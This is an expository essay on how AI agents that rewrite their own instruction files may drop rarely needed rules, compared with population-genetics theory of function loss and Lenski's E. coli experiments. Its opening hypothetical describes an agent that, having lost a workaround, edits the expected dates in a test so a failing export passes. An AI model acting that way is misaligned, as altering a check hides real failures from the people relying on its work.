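# Loss of Specialized Content in Self-Revised Agent Instructions

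## How agents revise their own instructions, and what can be lost

An AI agent is a language model running inside software that lets it act over many steps, for instance by searching a codebase, editing files or sending requests. Before starting, most agents read some standing text, which may be a system prompt, a playbook of past lessons, a skill (a short document on how to do one kind of job) or a project file such as CLAUDE.md. All of these count here as instruction files. People used to write these files, but agents increasingly write and rewrite them, sometimes with nobody checking what a new version leaves out. The question is whether this rewriting tends to drop specialized content, meaning the rules, facts and procedures that matter in only a small share of tasks.

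Suppose an agent maintains a company's billing software. Its instruction file includes the line "Run the test suite before every commit", which applies to nearly every task. A much later entry applies to about one task in a hundred: if the invoice export fails on the last day of a month, set the time zone to UTC and run it again, and do not edit the expected dates. Somebody once spent an afternoon finding this workaround, and nothing in the code would lead the agent to it. After two months the file has grown to 260 lines, and the agent is asked to tidy it. It keeps the testing rule word for word but shortens the workaround to "Check time-zone settings when date tests fail", which omits both the fix and the prohibition. The next time it tidies the file, it takes that line for generic advice and deletes it. The next thirty tasks go well, but when the export fails at the end of a month, the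 agent edits the expected dates.

Claude Code, the coding agent Anthropic builds on its Claude models, is a real product that comes close to this. Its documentation describes two kinds of standing text: CLAUDE.md files, which users write, and "auto memory", notes that Claude writes for itself. Only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the memory index load at the start of a conversation. When the index nears that limit, the software reminds Claude to shorten it, for example by merging or dropping stale entries. Claude then has to judge whether an entry is stale or just hasn't come up for a while.

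### The revision loop

Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Coding Agents*, a survey of 108 methods, write the process down formally. Adapted to an instruction file F at round t, it goes like this:

1. The agent carries out a task and leaves a record of its actions and their results.
2. The system collects feedback, such as a test result, an error message or a user's correction.
3. A language model, the rewriter, reads the current file and whatever record and feedback exist, and writes a candidate version F′. The rewriter is often the same model as the agent.
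4. A gate decides whether F′ is good enough to replace F(t).
5. If the gate accepts, F(t+1) = F′. Otherwise F(t+1) = F(t), and the old file stays in force.

The fitness signal is the score or feedback that determines which versions are kept. Many systems have no gate to reject revisions, and some have no feedback either. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (Guo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studies the simplest case, with neither. The rewriter is given a skill and a one-sentence topic and told to find problems and improve the text. Its output always replaces the old version.

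*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) describes an optimizer at the other extreme, built around a score. The optimizer picks an existing prompt, runs it on a small batch of training tasks, and shows a language model the traces, the scores and any error messages. The model writes a revised prompt, which the optimizer runs on the same batch. If the average score rises, the optimizer adds the new prompt to a pool of candidates and scores it on a separate validation set. When the budget runs out, it returns the candidate with the highest average validation score. A test set then measures how well that prompt does on tasks that were not used in the search.

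A month-end export failure could easily be missing from all of these. A batch of a few tasks will usually not include one. A validation set might include one or two, and if the test set has equally few, the published score will not reflect the damage either.

None of this changes the model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that hold the model's general knowledge and skill. Zhou and colleagues group memory, skills, tools and context as "assets", separate from the weights and from the program around the model. An edit to an asset takes effect at once, and anyone who kept the old copy can undo it. But the file may be the only place a piece of knowledge exists. If the agent deletes the command for running the tests, it can find the command again in the project's configuration. Such content is re-derivable, meaning that the model can produce it again from its training or by inspecting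 its surroundings. The agent could recover the UTC workaround only by repeating the afternoon's debugging.

However, some of what enters a file should later be removed. Zhou and colleagues point out that a successful patch does not show that a general debugging rule drawn from it is valid. Some hard-won workarounds will be wrong, or right only for the software version that prompted them.

How the rewriter makes its changes matters as much as whether a gate checks them afterward. In a wholesale rewrite, the model regenerates the entire file, so a line is kept only if the model reproduces it. If a line has a 98 percent chance of staying intact in each rewrite, and the rewrites are independent, its chance of staying intact through thirty of them is about 55 percent, even though no single version looks careless.

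Anthropic's *Dreams*, a feature in research preview, works in roughly this way. It reads an agent's memory store together with up to 100 past session transcripts and produces a new, reorganized store. The documentation describes the process as a synthesis pass and warns that instructions to change a particular sentence generally have no effect. Its sample instruction tells the model to focus on coding-style preferences and "ignore one-off debugging notes", a description that also fits the billing workaround. The old store remains untouched, so a user can compare the two and discard the new one, but this safeguard works only if the user checks.

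An itemized update adds or changes single entries and leaves the rest alone. *Agentic Context Engineering* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that gives each entry an identifier and two counters, which record how often the agent marked it helpful and how often harmful. A language model writes only the new or changed entries, and ordinary code merges them into the file. Old entries therefore survive unless a later step changes or removes them. The system's de-duplication step compares entries by similarity of meaning and prunes those that look redundant, so it can delete a specific workaround that looks a lot like the general advice next to it.

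### What specialized content costs

Rare content can be very valuable. A rule about restoring a deleted database may go unused for a year and then save the company. But a line in a file that loads every time burdens every task, including those it doesn't help. Suppose a line helps in a share p of tasks, provides a benefit b each time it helps, and adds a burden c to every task. It is worth keeping in that file if p × b is greater than c. For the workaround, p is 0.01, so b must be more than 100 times c. For the testing rule, b only has to be slightly greater than c.

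The most obvious part of c is tokens, the fragments of text that a model processes and providers charge for. *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (2026) cites an ETH Zurich evaluation in which project instruction files tended to lower success on real Python tasks and raise the cost of running the model by more than 20 percent.

Added instructions also take up a model's attention, which is less visible. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* describes an "attention budget" that every added token depletes, and measurements support this. Kutomanov's *Instruction Capacity* (2026) reviews a benchmark in which 20 models had to work up to 500 given words into a business report. When given all 500, the best model included 68 percent of them. Kutomanov also tested how many word-swapping rules a model could apply to meaningless text. GPT-4o mini, a small model,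 could handle about 37 rules while getting 95 percent of the swaps right. *Instruction Stacking Collapse* (2026) is closer to practice because it mixes instructions about format, length, citations and tone. The share of instructions that models followed fell from about 96 percent with a single instruction to 60 percent for Anthropic's Sonnet and 20 percent for GPT-5-mini with twenty. Newer models can probably follow more instructions, so these figures are better evidence that performance falls as instructions are added than for any particular threshold.

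*Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) attributes part of the decline to "soft conflicts", pairs of instructions that do not contradict each other but are hard to satisfy together. Outdated entries also conflict with the work. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of the line "Use print() for progress messages". Its author was describing the code as it was that day but worded the line as a command, and it still reads as one after the code has changed.

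Maintainers concerned about these drawbacks adopt policies that affect rare content most. vLLM's *Editing Agent Instructions*, the house rules of an open-source project for running language models, limits the main file to 200 lines. Under its rules, contributors should respond to a one-off incident by fixing the code where possible, and should offset each addition by removing or consolidating something else. Knowledge about one area goes into a separate guide, which loads only when an agent enters that area. Anthropic recommends a similar approach for Claude Code, using skills and rules tied to particular file paths. Moving a rule out of the main file reduces c without deleting anything, but the agent must then open the right document at the right moment.

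GitHub Copilot's memory feature goes further and automatically deletes any stored fact that isn't used for 28 days, though the 28 days may restart when Copilot validates and uses the fact. An agent that does three tasks a day completes 84 in 28 days. If each task independently has a 1 percent chance of needing the workaround, there is about a 43 percent chance that none of them will need it and it will be deleted. The testing rule would be used too often to come near the deadline.

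### Text loss and functional loss

Text loss means that the content is no longer in the file. Guo and colleagues count an item as lost if the new version omits it, states it incompletely or changes its meaning, and as kept if a paraphrase preserves its full meaning. By that standard, the billing workaround was already lost after the first tidying, although a line about time zones remained in its place. Searching the file for "time zone" would have missed the loss.

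Functional loss means that the agent no longer performs the tasks the content served. This can happen even when the text is intact. A model given too many instructions skips some of them, and *Instruction Stacking Collapse* stresses that no error appears when it does. Similarly, an entry pushed past the 200th line of Claude Code's memory index stays on disk but no longer loads. An agent can also lose text without functional loss, as when it deletes the test command, looks it up when needed, and works as well as before.

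*Do Self-Evolving Agents Forget?* (Yu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) defines capability erosion, which is close to functional loss. It occurs when an update raises the agent's average loss, a measure of error, on the kinds of task it met earlier. The definition does not depend on length, and a workflow can grow longer while the agent gets worse at its old work. How the average is weighted matters a good deal for rare tasks. If each task counts in proportion to its frequency, total failure on the month-end export lowers the success rate by one percentage point at most, a drop too small to distinguish from noise in most evaluations. An experimenter has to test the rare task separately to detect the failure.

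Functional loss can also stay hidden for a long time. Anthropic's engineers warn that compaction, which means summarizing a long conversation to free up space, can discard "subtle but critical context whose importance only becomes apparent later".

### The hypothesis and its rivals

The hypothesis is that under weak selection, content that tasks rarely need disappears after fewer revisions than content they often need. Selection is weak when scores or feedback seldom differ between a version that contains an item and one that lacks it. The hypothesis is wrong if rules for everyday work disappear as fast as rules for rare cases, and there is little to explain if hardly anything disappears.

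This hypothesis is hard to test fairly because rarely needed rules also tend to be long, odd and particular to one place, and a rewriter might drop them for any of those reasons. Guo and colleagues, for example, sort content by whether it lies outside the "model's prior". They ask the model to write ten skills from the topic alone and check whether any of them contains the item. This is different from measuring how often the content is needed, since a company's peculiar date format may matter in every task even though no model would write it unprompted. Evidence that rewriters drop unfamiliar content therefore supports the hypothesis only to the extent that unfamiliar content is also rarely needed.

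A rival account is that instruction files mainly accumulate text. Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, argues that adding an instruction is always easy, whereas deleting one safely requires knowing why it was written, and that reason soon gets lost. If so, the agent would be more likely to overlook the workaround among hundreds of other lines than to delete it, and the workaround could lose its effect while its text remained in the file.

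The other rival explanation is that the deleted text was not needed. Rewriters may be removing what the model already knows or can look up, along with rules that were mistaken or out of date. Guo and colleagues themselves treat improvement as a plausible outcome of rewriting, since a model might fill gaps and correct errors that the author left. If this explanation is right, agents should perform no worse without the deleted text. An experimenter can test this by restoring the deleted lines and checking whether the agent does better on the tasks that used them.

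Evolutionary biologists have studied a similar question for much longer. An instruction file changes from version to version, and a gate, where one exists, keeps some versions and discards others. Biologists speak of relaxed selection when a source of selection that helped maintain a trait weakens or disappears (Lahti, Johnson and colleagues, 2009, *Relaxed selection in the wild*). What then happens to the trait depends heavily on how much it reduces fitness. *The persistence and evolutionary consequences of vestigial behaviours* (Rayner, Sturiale and Bailey, 2022) explains that a useless trait may last a very long time if it doesn't reduce fitness, eroding slowly as neutral mutations build up, while selection actively removes a useless trait that greatly reduces fitness. The paper adds that a behaviour an animal shows only in certain situations may barely affect its fitness the rest of the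 time. A skill that loads on demand is in much the same position. The comparison is limited because mutations arise without regard to their effects, while a rewriter reads what it is changing. It may recognize a valuable workaround and protect it, or it may pull every file toward what it would have written anyway. Experiments on agents have to show whether biology's expectations about rare functions carry over.

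Those experiments appear below in order of increasing selection: rewriting with no selection, systems that use feedback but accept every new version, and optimizers that keep a version only if its score improves. The gap between common and rare content may not shrink steadily as selection strengthens. With no selection, a rule's usefulness can affect its survival only through the rewriter's guess about what matters. A score-based gate may protect the testing rule well before it protects the workaround, because the testing rule's absence affects scores on almost any batch of tasks. Moderate selection could therefore widen the gap before stronger selection closes it.

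## What population genetics predicts for rarely used functions

Some bacteria can digest a sugar they seldom encounter. Each time a cell divides, there is a small chance that a copying error breaks one of the genes needed to digest it. While the sugar is absent, a cell with a broken gene does as well as its neighbors, or slightly better if it no longer makes an unused enzyme. Population genetics, the mathematical study of how gene variants spread and disappear, gives fairly definite answers about how often the sugar must appear for the ability to last.

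Most of the calculations below are for haploid organisms, which carry one copy of each gene, that reproduce without mixing their genes. The algebra is simpler than for animals, and these organisms are also more like an instruction file, which usually holds one copy of each rule.

### Mutation-selection balance

Start with a gene that every cell needs all the time. A cell with a working copy has fitness 1, where fitness means the expected number of offspring relative to a cell in perfect order. A cell with a broken copy has fitness 1 − s. Let u be the chance that a working copy breaks in one generation, and q the share of cells with a broken copy. Mutations that repair a broken gene are rare enough to ignore. In each generation:

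1. Selection acts. Average fitness is 1 − sq, so the share of working copies rises from 1 − q to (1 − q)/(1 − sq).
2. Mutation then breaks a fraction u of them, which leaves (1 − q)(1 − u)/(1 − sq).
3. The share stops changing when this equals 1 − q. That requires 1 − sq = 1 − u, so q = u/s.

The mutation load is the fall in average fitness that these recurring mutations cause. Here it is s × q, which equals u, so the load does not depend on how severe the damage is.

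If the mutation rate u is one in a million, a lethal mutation turns up in one newborn cell in a million. A mutation that lowers fitness by a thousandth builds up until one cell in a thousand carries it. Either way the population loses a millionth of its average fitness, because the milder mutation does a thousandth of the harm to each carrier but has a thousand times as many carriers.

The geneticist J.B.S. Haldane published this result in 1937 (reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane*, 1990). He studied organisms with two copies of each gene, for which the load is about u if a mutation does harm only when both copies carry it, and about 2u if one copy is enough. Summing over all genes, he found that the total load depends on the total rate of harmful mutation and hardly at all on what the individual mutations do.

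Haldane states that this balance requires the harm to be large enough to keep the broken gene rare. In the haploid case, s must be larger than u. If it is smaller, no balance exists, because mutation breaks working copies faster than selection can replace them. Genes in constant use rarely face this problem, since their s is usually thousands of times larger than u, but a gene that is useful once in ten thousand generations may not have that margin.

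*Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference* (Iacovacci, 2026) applies the same accounting to any number of types and splits the change in average fitness into two parts. Selection contributes the variance in fitness divided by average fitness, which is never negative. Mutation contributes the average effect of new mutations, which is usually negative. At the balance point the two cancel. If the environment changes and the gene becomes useless, the extreme case of relaxed selection, working and broken copies have equal fitness. Both parts are then zero and average fitness does not change, but the share of working copies is multiplied by 1 − u every generation. Someone who measured only average fitness would see no decline until the gene was needed again.

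### How often a function must be useful

A whole function usually depends on many positions in the DNA, and a mutation at any of them can break it. With 1,000 such positions, each mutating once in a billion generations, the total rate of these mutations, U, is 0.000001 per generation. If the function raises a cell's fitness by b in the fraction f of generations when it is needed, and carrying it lowers fitness by c in every generation, its average advantage is f·b − c.

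Relative to cells without the function, cells with it multiply by about 1 + f·b − c per generation, and a share 1 − U of their offspring inherit it intact. They hold their ground if (1 + f·b − c)(1 − U) is greater than 1. Since all these quantities are small, this comes to

f·b − c > U.

The earlier test for whether a line is worth keeping in an instruction file, p × b > c, is this inequality without the mutation term.

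Suppose U = 0.000001 and b = 0.1, so the function increases a cell's number of offspring by 10 percent when it is needed. If carrying the function reduces that number by 0.01 percent (c = 0.0001), f must exceed 0.00101, so the need must arise at least about once in a thousand generations. If carrying it has no effect (c = 0), f need only exceed 0.00001, or once in 100,000 generations, which is about a hundredth as often.

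A disadvantage this small can be enough for a function to be lost, yet a biologist would have great trouble measuring it. Haldane calculated that detecting a difference in survival of 0.1 percent would take at least sixteen million individuals. The disadvantage in the example is one-tenth as large, and because the required sample grows with the inverse square of the difference, detecting it would take more than a billion.

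Broken copies become gradually more common as use falls toward the threshold. With c = 0, the average advantage f·b replaces s in the formula for broken copies, so their share is U/(f·b). For a function in constant use, that is one cell in 100,000. If cells need the function in 1 percent of generations, the share is one in 1,000, and at 0.01 percent it is one in ten. At 0.001 percent, working copies disappear. The load stays at one millionth down to the threshold, so average fitness gives almost no indication that the function is close to being lost.

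Genes that cells use only in some conditions should therefore vary more between individuals than genes in constant use. *Conditional expression explains molecular evolution of social genes in a microbe* found this pattern in genes for social behavior and in other genes that were inactive throughout the measured life cycle. The match is imperfect because the extra variation included changes that do not alter the protein, and weaker selection on the protein does not by itself explain those.

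The dilution also slows improvement. *The problem of mediocre generalists* (Visher and Boots, 2020) reviews arguments by Kawecki and Whitlock about organisms that spend a whole generation in one environment while their offspring may land in another. In each generation, selection acts only on the functions the current environment requires. Beneficial mutations specific to other environments have less chance of spreading, and harmful ones have less chance of disappearing. A generalist could therefore begin as good as the specialists in every environment and still decay. Whitlock adds that if a broader diet supports a proportionately larger population, the extra mutations can make up for the weaker selection, although each improvement then takes longer to spread.

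### Why long gaps matter as well as averages

The inequality above uses only the average frequency of need. That works if the occasions are spread fairly evenly, but if they are not, two functions with the same average can have very different chances of being retained.

Suppose cells need a function in 1 percent of generations, with the same values of U, b and c as before. If the need arises every hundredth generation, the average advantage is 0.0009, about 900 times U, and the function is safe. Suppose instead that the need lasts for 10,000 consecutive generations and then disappears for 990,000. The average is the same, but during the gap, cells with a broken copy keep appearing and slowly spread because they avoid the cost. By the end, the expected share of cells with a working copy is less than one in 10 to the power of 41, so no real population would contain even one, and selection would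 have nothing to restore when the need returned. If the function has no cost, about 37 percent of cells still have it when the gap ends, and selection quickly restores it.

*The loss of adaptive plasticity during long periods of environmental stasis* (Masel, King and Maughan, 2007) analyzes a harsher version. The organisms have adaptive plasticity, the ability to adjust to a changed environment. The environment changes at a rate of θ per generation, and each change kills every individual that has lost the ability. Let τ be the average time a population would take to lose the ability if the environment never changed. The central result compares τ with the average gap between changes, 1/θ. A single population keeps the ability for at least 100 million generations on average if τ is more than 18 times the average gap, provided that mutations are common enough in the population and changes are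 not too rare relative to its size. For example, if τ is 500,000 generations, the environment has to change at least once every 28,000 generations, approximately.

The average gap must be much shorter than the time to loss because, if changes arrive at random, some gaps last far longer than the average. About 5 percent are at least three times as long, and one in 22,000 is at least ten times as long. Over enough gaps, a very long one is nearly certain, and a single one is enough for the function to be lost.

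The scale of τ depends mainly on the term 1/(U + c/2). With U at one in a million, that term is a million generations if the ability has no cost and about 20,000 if the cost c is 0.0001. Population size makes little difference because τ depends only on the logarithm of population size. Dividing the organisms among several local populations helps much more. τ then has to be only 1.3 times the average gap, presumably because a population that has lost the ability dies in the next change and leaves room for one that kept it.

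Selection cannot favor a trait for its usefulness several generations later. Rago, Kouvaris and colleagues (2019), in *How adaptive plasticity evolves when selected against*, start from the fact that selection on individuals acts only on differences within a generation. In their simulations, slow environmental change drove plasticity to zero, while fast change preserved some of it. Their explanation is that a population that adapts quickly to current conditions follows the short-term optimum, whereas inefficient short-term selection leaves some plasticity in place.

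Some organisms can switch a gene off and later switch it on again. Lancaster and Masel (2009), in *The Evolution of Reversible Switches in the Presence of Irreversible Mimics*, point out that a switched-off gene and a broken one give an organism the same fitness in the short term. The broken gene becomes a disadvantage only when the organism needs it again, and by then the broken version may have replaced the working one in the population.

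### Drift, and the limit it sets on selection

The derivations so far assumed a population so large that chance evens out. In a real population, a cell may die early or leave many descendants for reasons unrelated to its genes. The resulting random change in a variant's frequency is called drift.

The strength of genetic drift depends on population size N. In one generation, chance typically changes a variant's share of the population by roughly 1/√N. These random changes add up with the square root of time, so after N generations drift alone can make a moderately common variant extinct or universal. A steady selective advantage, a, adds up to about a × N over the same period, so chance determines the outcome if a is well below 1/N.

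The standard formula for the probability that a new variant takes over gives the rate at which a function is lost, based on the average advantage of keeping it, a = f·b − c. If a is zero, broken versions replace working ones across the whole population at rate U per generation, whatever the population's size. The rate is still about 90 percent of U when a is 0.1/N, but falls to about 1/2,200 of U when a is 5/N. The formula assumes that new mutations are rare enough to spread one at a time, but the sharp change around 1/N does not depend much on details like this.

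So selection can maintain a rarely used function only if f·b − c exceeds both about U and about 1/N. In a population of 10,000, a function with b = 0.1 and c = 0 has to be useful in about 0.1 percent of generations, a hundred times the figure for a very large population. Above a million individuals, U is larger than 1/N, so further population growth no longer lowers the requirement. Biologists call the limit set by 1/N the drift barrier, because selection can't maintain or improve a trait once the remaining advantage is smaller than that. N is the effective population size, which measures how strongly chance operates. It is often far smaller than the number of organisms alive, for example because the population passed through a crash.

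Drift also outweighs selection against small fitness burdens. A burden below 1/N gives cells without the function no reliable advantage, so in small populations a function with a slight burden decays as slowly as one with none.

In a finite population, evolution favors preparing for an occasional emergency only if the emergency happens often enough. King and Masel (2007), in *The evolution of bet-hedging adaptations to rare scenarios*, studied strategies that prepare for an event that may not come. In a simplified case with a population of size N, evolution favors such a strategy by a ratio of at least R if N times its selective advantage exceeds log R and N times the rate of the event exceeds √R. For R = 100, the event must occur at least ten times every N generations, which is once in 100 generations for a population of 1,000 and once in 100,000 for a population of a million.

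### Muller's ratchet

Hermann Muller described in 1964 how drift can damage an asexual population, in which offspring copy a single parent's genes, even when every mutation is harmful enough for selection to oppose it. If harmful mutations arise across the whole genome at a total rate G per generation, and each lowers fitness by a fraction s, then cells in a large population carry an average of G/s harmful mutations once mutation and selection balance. The share of cells with none is e^(−G/s).

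If G is 0.1 and s is 0.1, that share is 37 percent, and the mutation-free cells are in no danger of dying out. If s is 0.01, the share is about 0.005 percent. In a population of 100,000 that is four or five cells, and eventually all of them will die without leaving mutation-free offspring. The best remaining cells then carry one mutation. Without reverse mutation, or recombination to combine the undamaged parts of different genomes, the population can't rebuild the lost class. The next class can then be lost the same way, and so can each one after it, which is why biologists call the process a ratchet. If the damage lowers fertility enough for the population to shrink, drift becomes stronger and classes are lost faster.

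Mild mutations drive Muller's ratchet more readily than severe ones. Damage to a rarely used function has a mild average effect because it harms cells only in the few generations that need the function, so asexual populations accumulate such damage most easily. This argument does not assume that keeping the function reduces fitness.

### The error threshold

Manfred Eigen, a chemist studying the origin of life, derived a limit in 1971 on how much genetic information a population can maintain. Take a best sequence with L positions, each of which is copied wrongly with probability ε. A copy is free of errors with probability (1 − ε)^L, which is close to e^(−εL). If the best sequence makes σ times as many copies as the average of the others, it keeps its place only if

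σ × e^(−εL) > 1, or L < ln(σ)/ε.

With σ = 10 and one copying error per 10,000 positions, L can be at most about 23,000. Raising σ to 100 only doubles this limit, whereas reducing the error rate tenfold raises it tenfold. The limit is called the error threshold. Beyond it, the best sequence nearly disappears and the population spreads across many different mutants. L counts only the positions where a change affects fitness, so a genome can contain any amount of other DNA, but selection cannot preserve information there.

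The condition f·b − c > U applies this inequality to a single function, with 1 + f·b − c in place of σ and U in place of εL. A population can therefore cross the threshold for one function while the rest of its genome is not at risk. It crosses the threshold first for rarely used functions, because their average advantage is smallest.

Researchers disagree about how far the threshold for a whole genome applies to real organisms. The sharp collapse depends on the assumption in Eigen's simplest model that all mutants are equally unfit, however many errors they carry. If each additional mutation lowers fitness by the same fraction, as in the ratchet calculation, the share of mutation-free genomes in an infinite population is e^(−G/s). This share becomes very small as G rises but never reaches zero, and the population does not collapse at any particular point. Günter Wagner and Peter Krall pointed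 out this difference between the two kinds of model in 1993.

RNA viruses are the usual test case. They have short genomes and copy them inaccurately, as Eigen's limit would suggest, and drugs that raise the mutation rate can destroy a viral population. Supporters of the theory have taken this as evidence that these viruses live close to the threshold. James Bull, Rafael Sanjuán and Claus Wilke argued in 2007 for a different explanation, lethal mutagenesis. If each virus would leave R successful descendants without harmful mutations, and a fraction e^(−G) of offspring escape such mutations, the population shrinks when R × e^(−G) is below 1. This condition determines whether the number of viruses falls, whereas Eigen's similar inequality determines which sequence outcompetes the others. A population can therefore cross Eigen's threshold and still grow if the mutants that take over reproduce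 well enough.

The dispute matters less for bacteria. If each of 5,000 genes has one harmful mutation per million generations, G is 0.005 and the best sequence needs an advantage of only half a percent over the rest, so bacteria are far from the threshold for the whole genome. The condition for a single function holds regardless of the dispute, because it involves only two types of cell, those with the function and those without it, and does not depend on how further mutations combine.

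### From broken genes to missing ones

A broken gene is still mostly intact, and a lucky mutation might repair it, but in bacteria it tends not to last long. Alex Mira, Howard Ochman and Nancy Moran showed in 2001 that deletions in bacterial genomes remove more DNA than insertions add. Selection normally eliminates deletions that hit something useful, but it doesn't eliminate deletions in DNA that has no use, so that DNA is gradually lost.

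This deletion bias doesn't depend on any advantage of having less DNA. *Buchnera*, a bacterium that lives inside aphids, has a genome of about 640,000 base pairs, against 4.6 million in *E. coli*. Selection for efficiency could also shrink a genome, but *Buchnera* passes between aphids in small numbers, so drift is strong and selection for small gains in efficiency should be weak. Deletion bias is therefore the more natural explanation for at least part of the shrinkage. It assumes that selection has already stopped protecting the DNA, so it explains why dead genes disappear but not why they died. Bacteria that exchange DNA with their neighbors can regain a deleted gene, but *Buchnera* has little opportunity to do so because it is sealed inside an insect.

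Decay can also spread from one gene to the genes that work with it. Bacteria often arrange genes for a single task in an operon, a group that the cell reads as one unit. If one gene breaks and the task becomes impossible, the others no longer provide a benefit, even if they are intact. *Gene Decay in Shigella as an Incipient Stage of Host-Adaptation* looked for this effect in *Shigella*, a group of bacteria that cause dysentery. In *Shigella dysenteriae*, intact genes in damaged operons were accumulating protein-changing mutations about as fast as the broken genes beside them, and both were accumulating them faster than genes elsewhere. Other *Shigella* strains showed no such difference. The paper suggests that they began to decay more recently, which is plausible, but the comparison does not test it. If the pattern holds more widely, the chance of recovering a function falls quickly after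 the first break, because several genes then need repair.

### Selection against complexity

In Haldane's calculation, each gene adds a small load regardless of which other genes are present. Held, Klemmer and Lässig (2019) argue in *Survival of the simplest in microbial evolution* that in organisms with little recombination, each additional gene also makes the others harder to maintain.

The model treats each gene as a protein that must fold into a stable shape. Stability can change by small amounts, so each gene can have slightly harmful and slightly beneficial mutations. Because the genes do not recombine, beneficial mutations in different cells compete, and only one lineage can take over the population. Any harmful mutations in that lineage spread with it. With more genes, there are more fitness differences between lineages, so takeovers happen faster. This reduces the effective population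 size, which weakens selection on every gene.

The load therefore rises with the square of the number of genes g. For a microbe with 5,000 genes, a mutation rate of one in a million per gene and a population of 100 million, Held and colleagues estimate that 10 percent more genes would lower fitness by about 0.03. If genes are simply intact or broken, the reduction is 0.0005, which is Haldane's rule again, with 500 extra genes each contributing one millionth.

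The model also contains a stricter condition for keeping a gene. Genes whose total contribution to fitness is well above a threshold are very rarely lost, while genes near or below it disappear at close to the neutral rate. The threshold is about u × g/g₀, where u is the gene's mutation rate, g is the number of genes in the genome, and g₀ is the number at which the interference begins. In the simulations g₀ was around 100, so a gene in a genome of 5,000 would need an advantage of roughly fifty times its mutation rate. The simple inequality requires an advantage of only one times that rate. The exact multiple changes with population size, but a marginal function is safer in a small genome than in a large one.

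These results come from theory and simulation, and the quadratic rise depends on how fitness responds to partial damage. If genes are either intact or broken, the load rises linearly with the number of genes until Muller's ratchet sets in at roughly (a/u) × log(N × a) genes, where a is the advantage each gene provides. For the microbe above, that is about 11,500 genes if a is 0.001, but only about 920 if a is 0.0001. Under either assumption about damage, an asexual organism can maintain far fewer functions of small average value than of large value. In the model, the extra load disappears once the recombination rate exceeds roughly the genome-wide mutation rate. Held and colleagues estimate that the load takes around a million generations to build up, so a microbe can pick up useful genes without much penalty on shorter time scales.

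### Loss with and without a cost

Mutation accumulation is biologists' term for the slow decay of an unprotected function. The other main cause of loss is antagonistic pleiotropy, in which the change that destroys the function is beneficial elsewhere, so selection spreads it. A change that saves the cost c is a simple case. Visher and Boots note that researchers long explained specialization mainly by such trade-offs, and began to take mutation accumulation seriously partly because measurements often failed to find the trade-offs.

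| Cause of loss | Main assumptions | Loss if carrying is free (c = 0)? |
|---|---|---|
| Mutation outpaces a diluted advantage | Very large population, evenly spread use, no repair | Yes, if f·b is below U |
| Long gaps between uses | Finite population, no outside source of the gene | Yes, but much more slowly than with a cost |
| Drift | Small effective population | Yes, if f·b is below about 1/N |
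| Muller's ratchet | Finite population, no recombination, little reverse mutation | Yes |
| Error threshold | Very large population, mutants similar in fitness | Yes |
| Deletion bias | Deletions remove more than insertions add | Yes, for DNA already without use |
| Interference between genes | Little recombination, damage by degrees | Yes |
| Antagonistic pleiotropy | The damaging change helps elsewhere | No |

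A function can therefore be lost even if carrying it doesn't reduce fitness, but it is lost much faster if it does. Suppose a function with U = 0.000001 becomes completely useless in a large population. If carrying it has no effect on fitness, half the cells will have lost it after about 690,000 generations, compared with about 46,000 if carrying it reduces fitness by 0.0001.

The two causes also respond differently to the mutation rate. With ten times as many mutations, a function that doesn't affect fitness decays ten times as fast, reaching the half-way point after 69,000 generations. A function that lowers fitness reaches it after about 23,000, only twice as early as before, because broken copies take longer to spread than to arise. Experimenters can therefore tell the causes apart by comparing how fast ordinary lineages and lineages with a raised mutation rate lose functions they no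 longer need.

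## Experiments on organisms that no longer need a function

In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli* from one ancestral strain, with glucose as the only food they could use. Every day, laboratory staff move a hundredth of each population to a fresh flask, where the cells go through about 6.6 generations. For tens of thousands of generations, the bacteria have had little use for their genes for digesting other foods. The staff also freeze samples throughout the experiment, so researchers can grow an ancestor alongside its distant descendants and measure which abilities the descendants have lost.

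Several populations in the experiment happened to acquire defects in DNA repair that raised their mutation rates about a hundredfold, and comparing them with the others can distinguish mutation accumulation from antagonistic pleiotropy. The timing of losses and their similarity across populations also help distinguish the two. Under mutation accumulation, losses should build up steadily and differ between populations, whereas under antagonistic pleiotropy, most losses should come early, while the bacteria are adapting fastest, and most populations should lose the same abilities.

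### Twelve populations on a glucose diet

Cooper (2000), in *Consequences of Ecological Specialization in Long-Term Evolving Populations of Escherichia coli*, made all three comparisons over the first 20,000 generations. Cooper and Lenski published the result in *Nature* the same year. The measurements came from plates with 95 wells, each holding a different food and a dye that changes color as cells respire. Sixty-four of the foods gave usable readings. The populations as a group had become worse at using nine of these after 2,000 generations, and 16 after both 10,000 and 20,000. Three populations had high mutation rates for most of that time, but their diets were not significantly narrower than the others'. Three populations is a small sample, but all the evidence favored antagonistic pleiotropy.

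The clearest case was ribose, a sugar that all twelve populations lost the ability to use within 2,000 generations. A mobile piece of DNA sits next to the ribose genes and often causes their deletion, so mutants that could not use ribose kept appearing. Cooper found that this deletion alone made cells grow slightly better on glucose. Models suggested that the deletion also spread by occurring in cells that carried other, more beneficial mutations. Although the deletion was beneficial, the loss was so quick and uniform partly because the deletion occurred unusually often.

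Fourteen years later, the general conclusion looked much weaker. Leiby and Marx (2014), in *Metabolic Erosion Primarily Through Mutation Accumulation, and Not Tradeoffs, Drives Limited Evolution*, repeated the dye test on bacteria from generations 20,000 and 50,000. The test indicated that the populations had become worse at using glucose, the one food on which they had certainly improved. It also failed to identify a strain that had evolved the ability to eat citrate, another ingredient of the medium. Leiby and Marx therefore measured growth directly, mostly on foods for which the dye had indicated widespread losses. The table counts the strain-food combinations in which growth was faster or slower than the ancestor's.

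| Strains | Generation | Faster | Slower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary mutation rate | 20,000 | 118 | 58 |
| High mutation rate | 20,000 | 47 | 41 |
| Ordinary mutation rate | 50,000 | 80 | 52 |
| High mutation rate | 50,000 | 39 | 115 |

After more than twenty years on glucose, the strains with ordinary mutation rates had improved on other foods more often than they declined. Most of the decay was in the high-mutation strains, and most of it came after generation 20,000, as mutation accumulation predicts. Five of the seven high-mutation strains grew more slowly, or not at all, on nearly every other food. Of the two exceptions, one had acquired its high mutation rate late, and the other lived partly on the remains of dead cells, so it still needed a varied diet.

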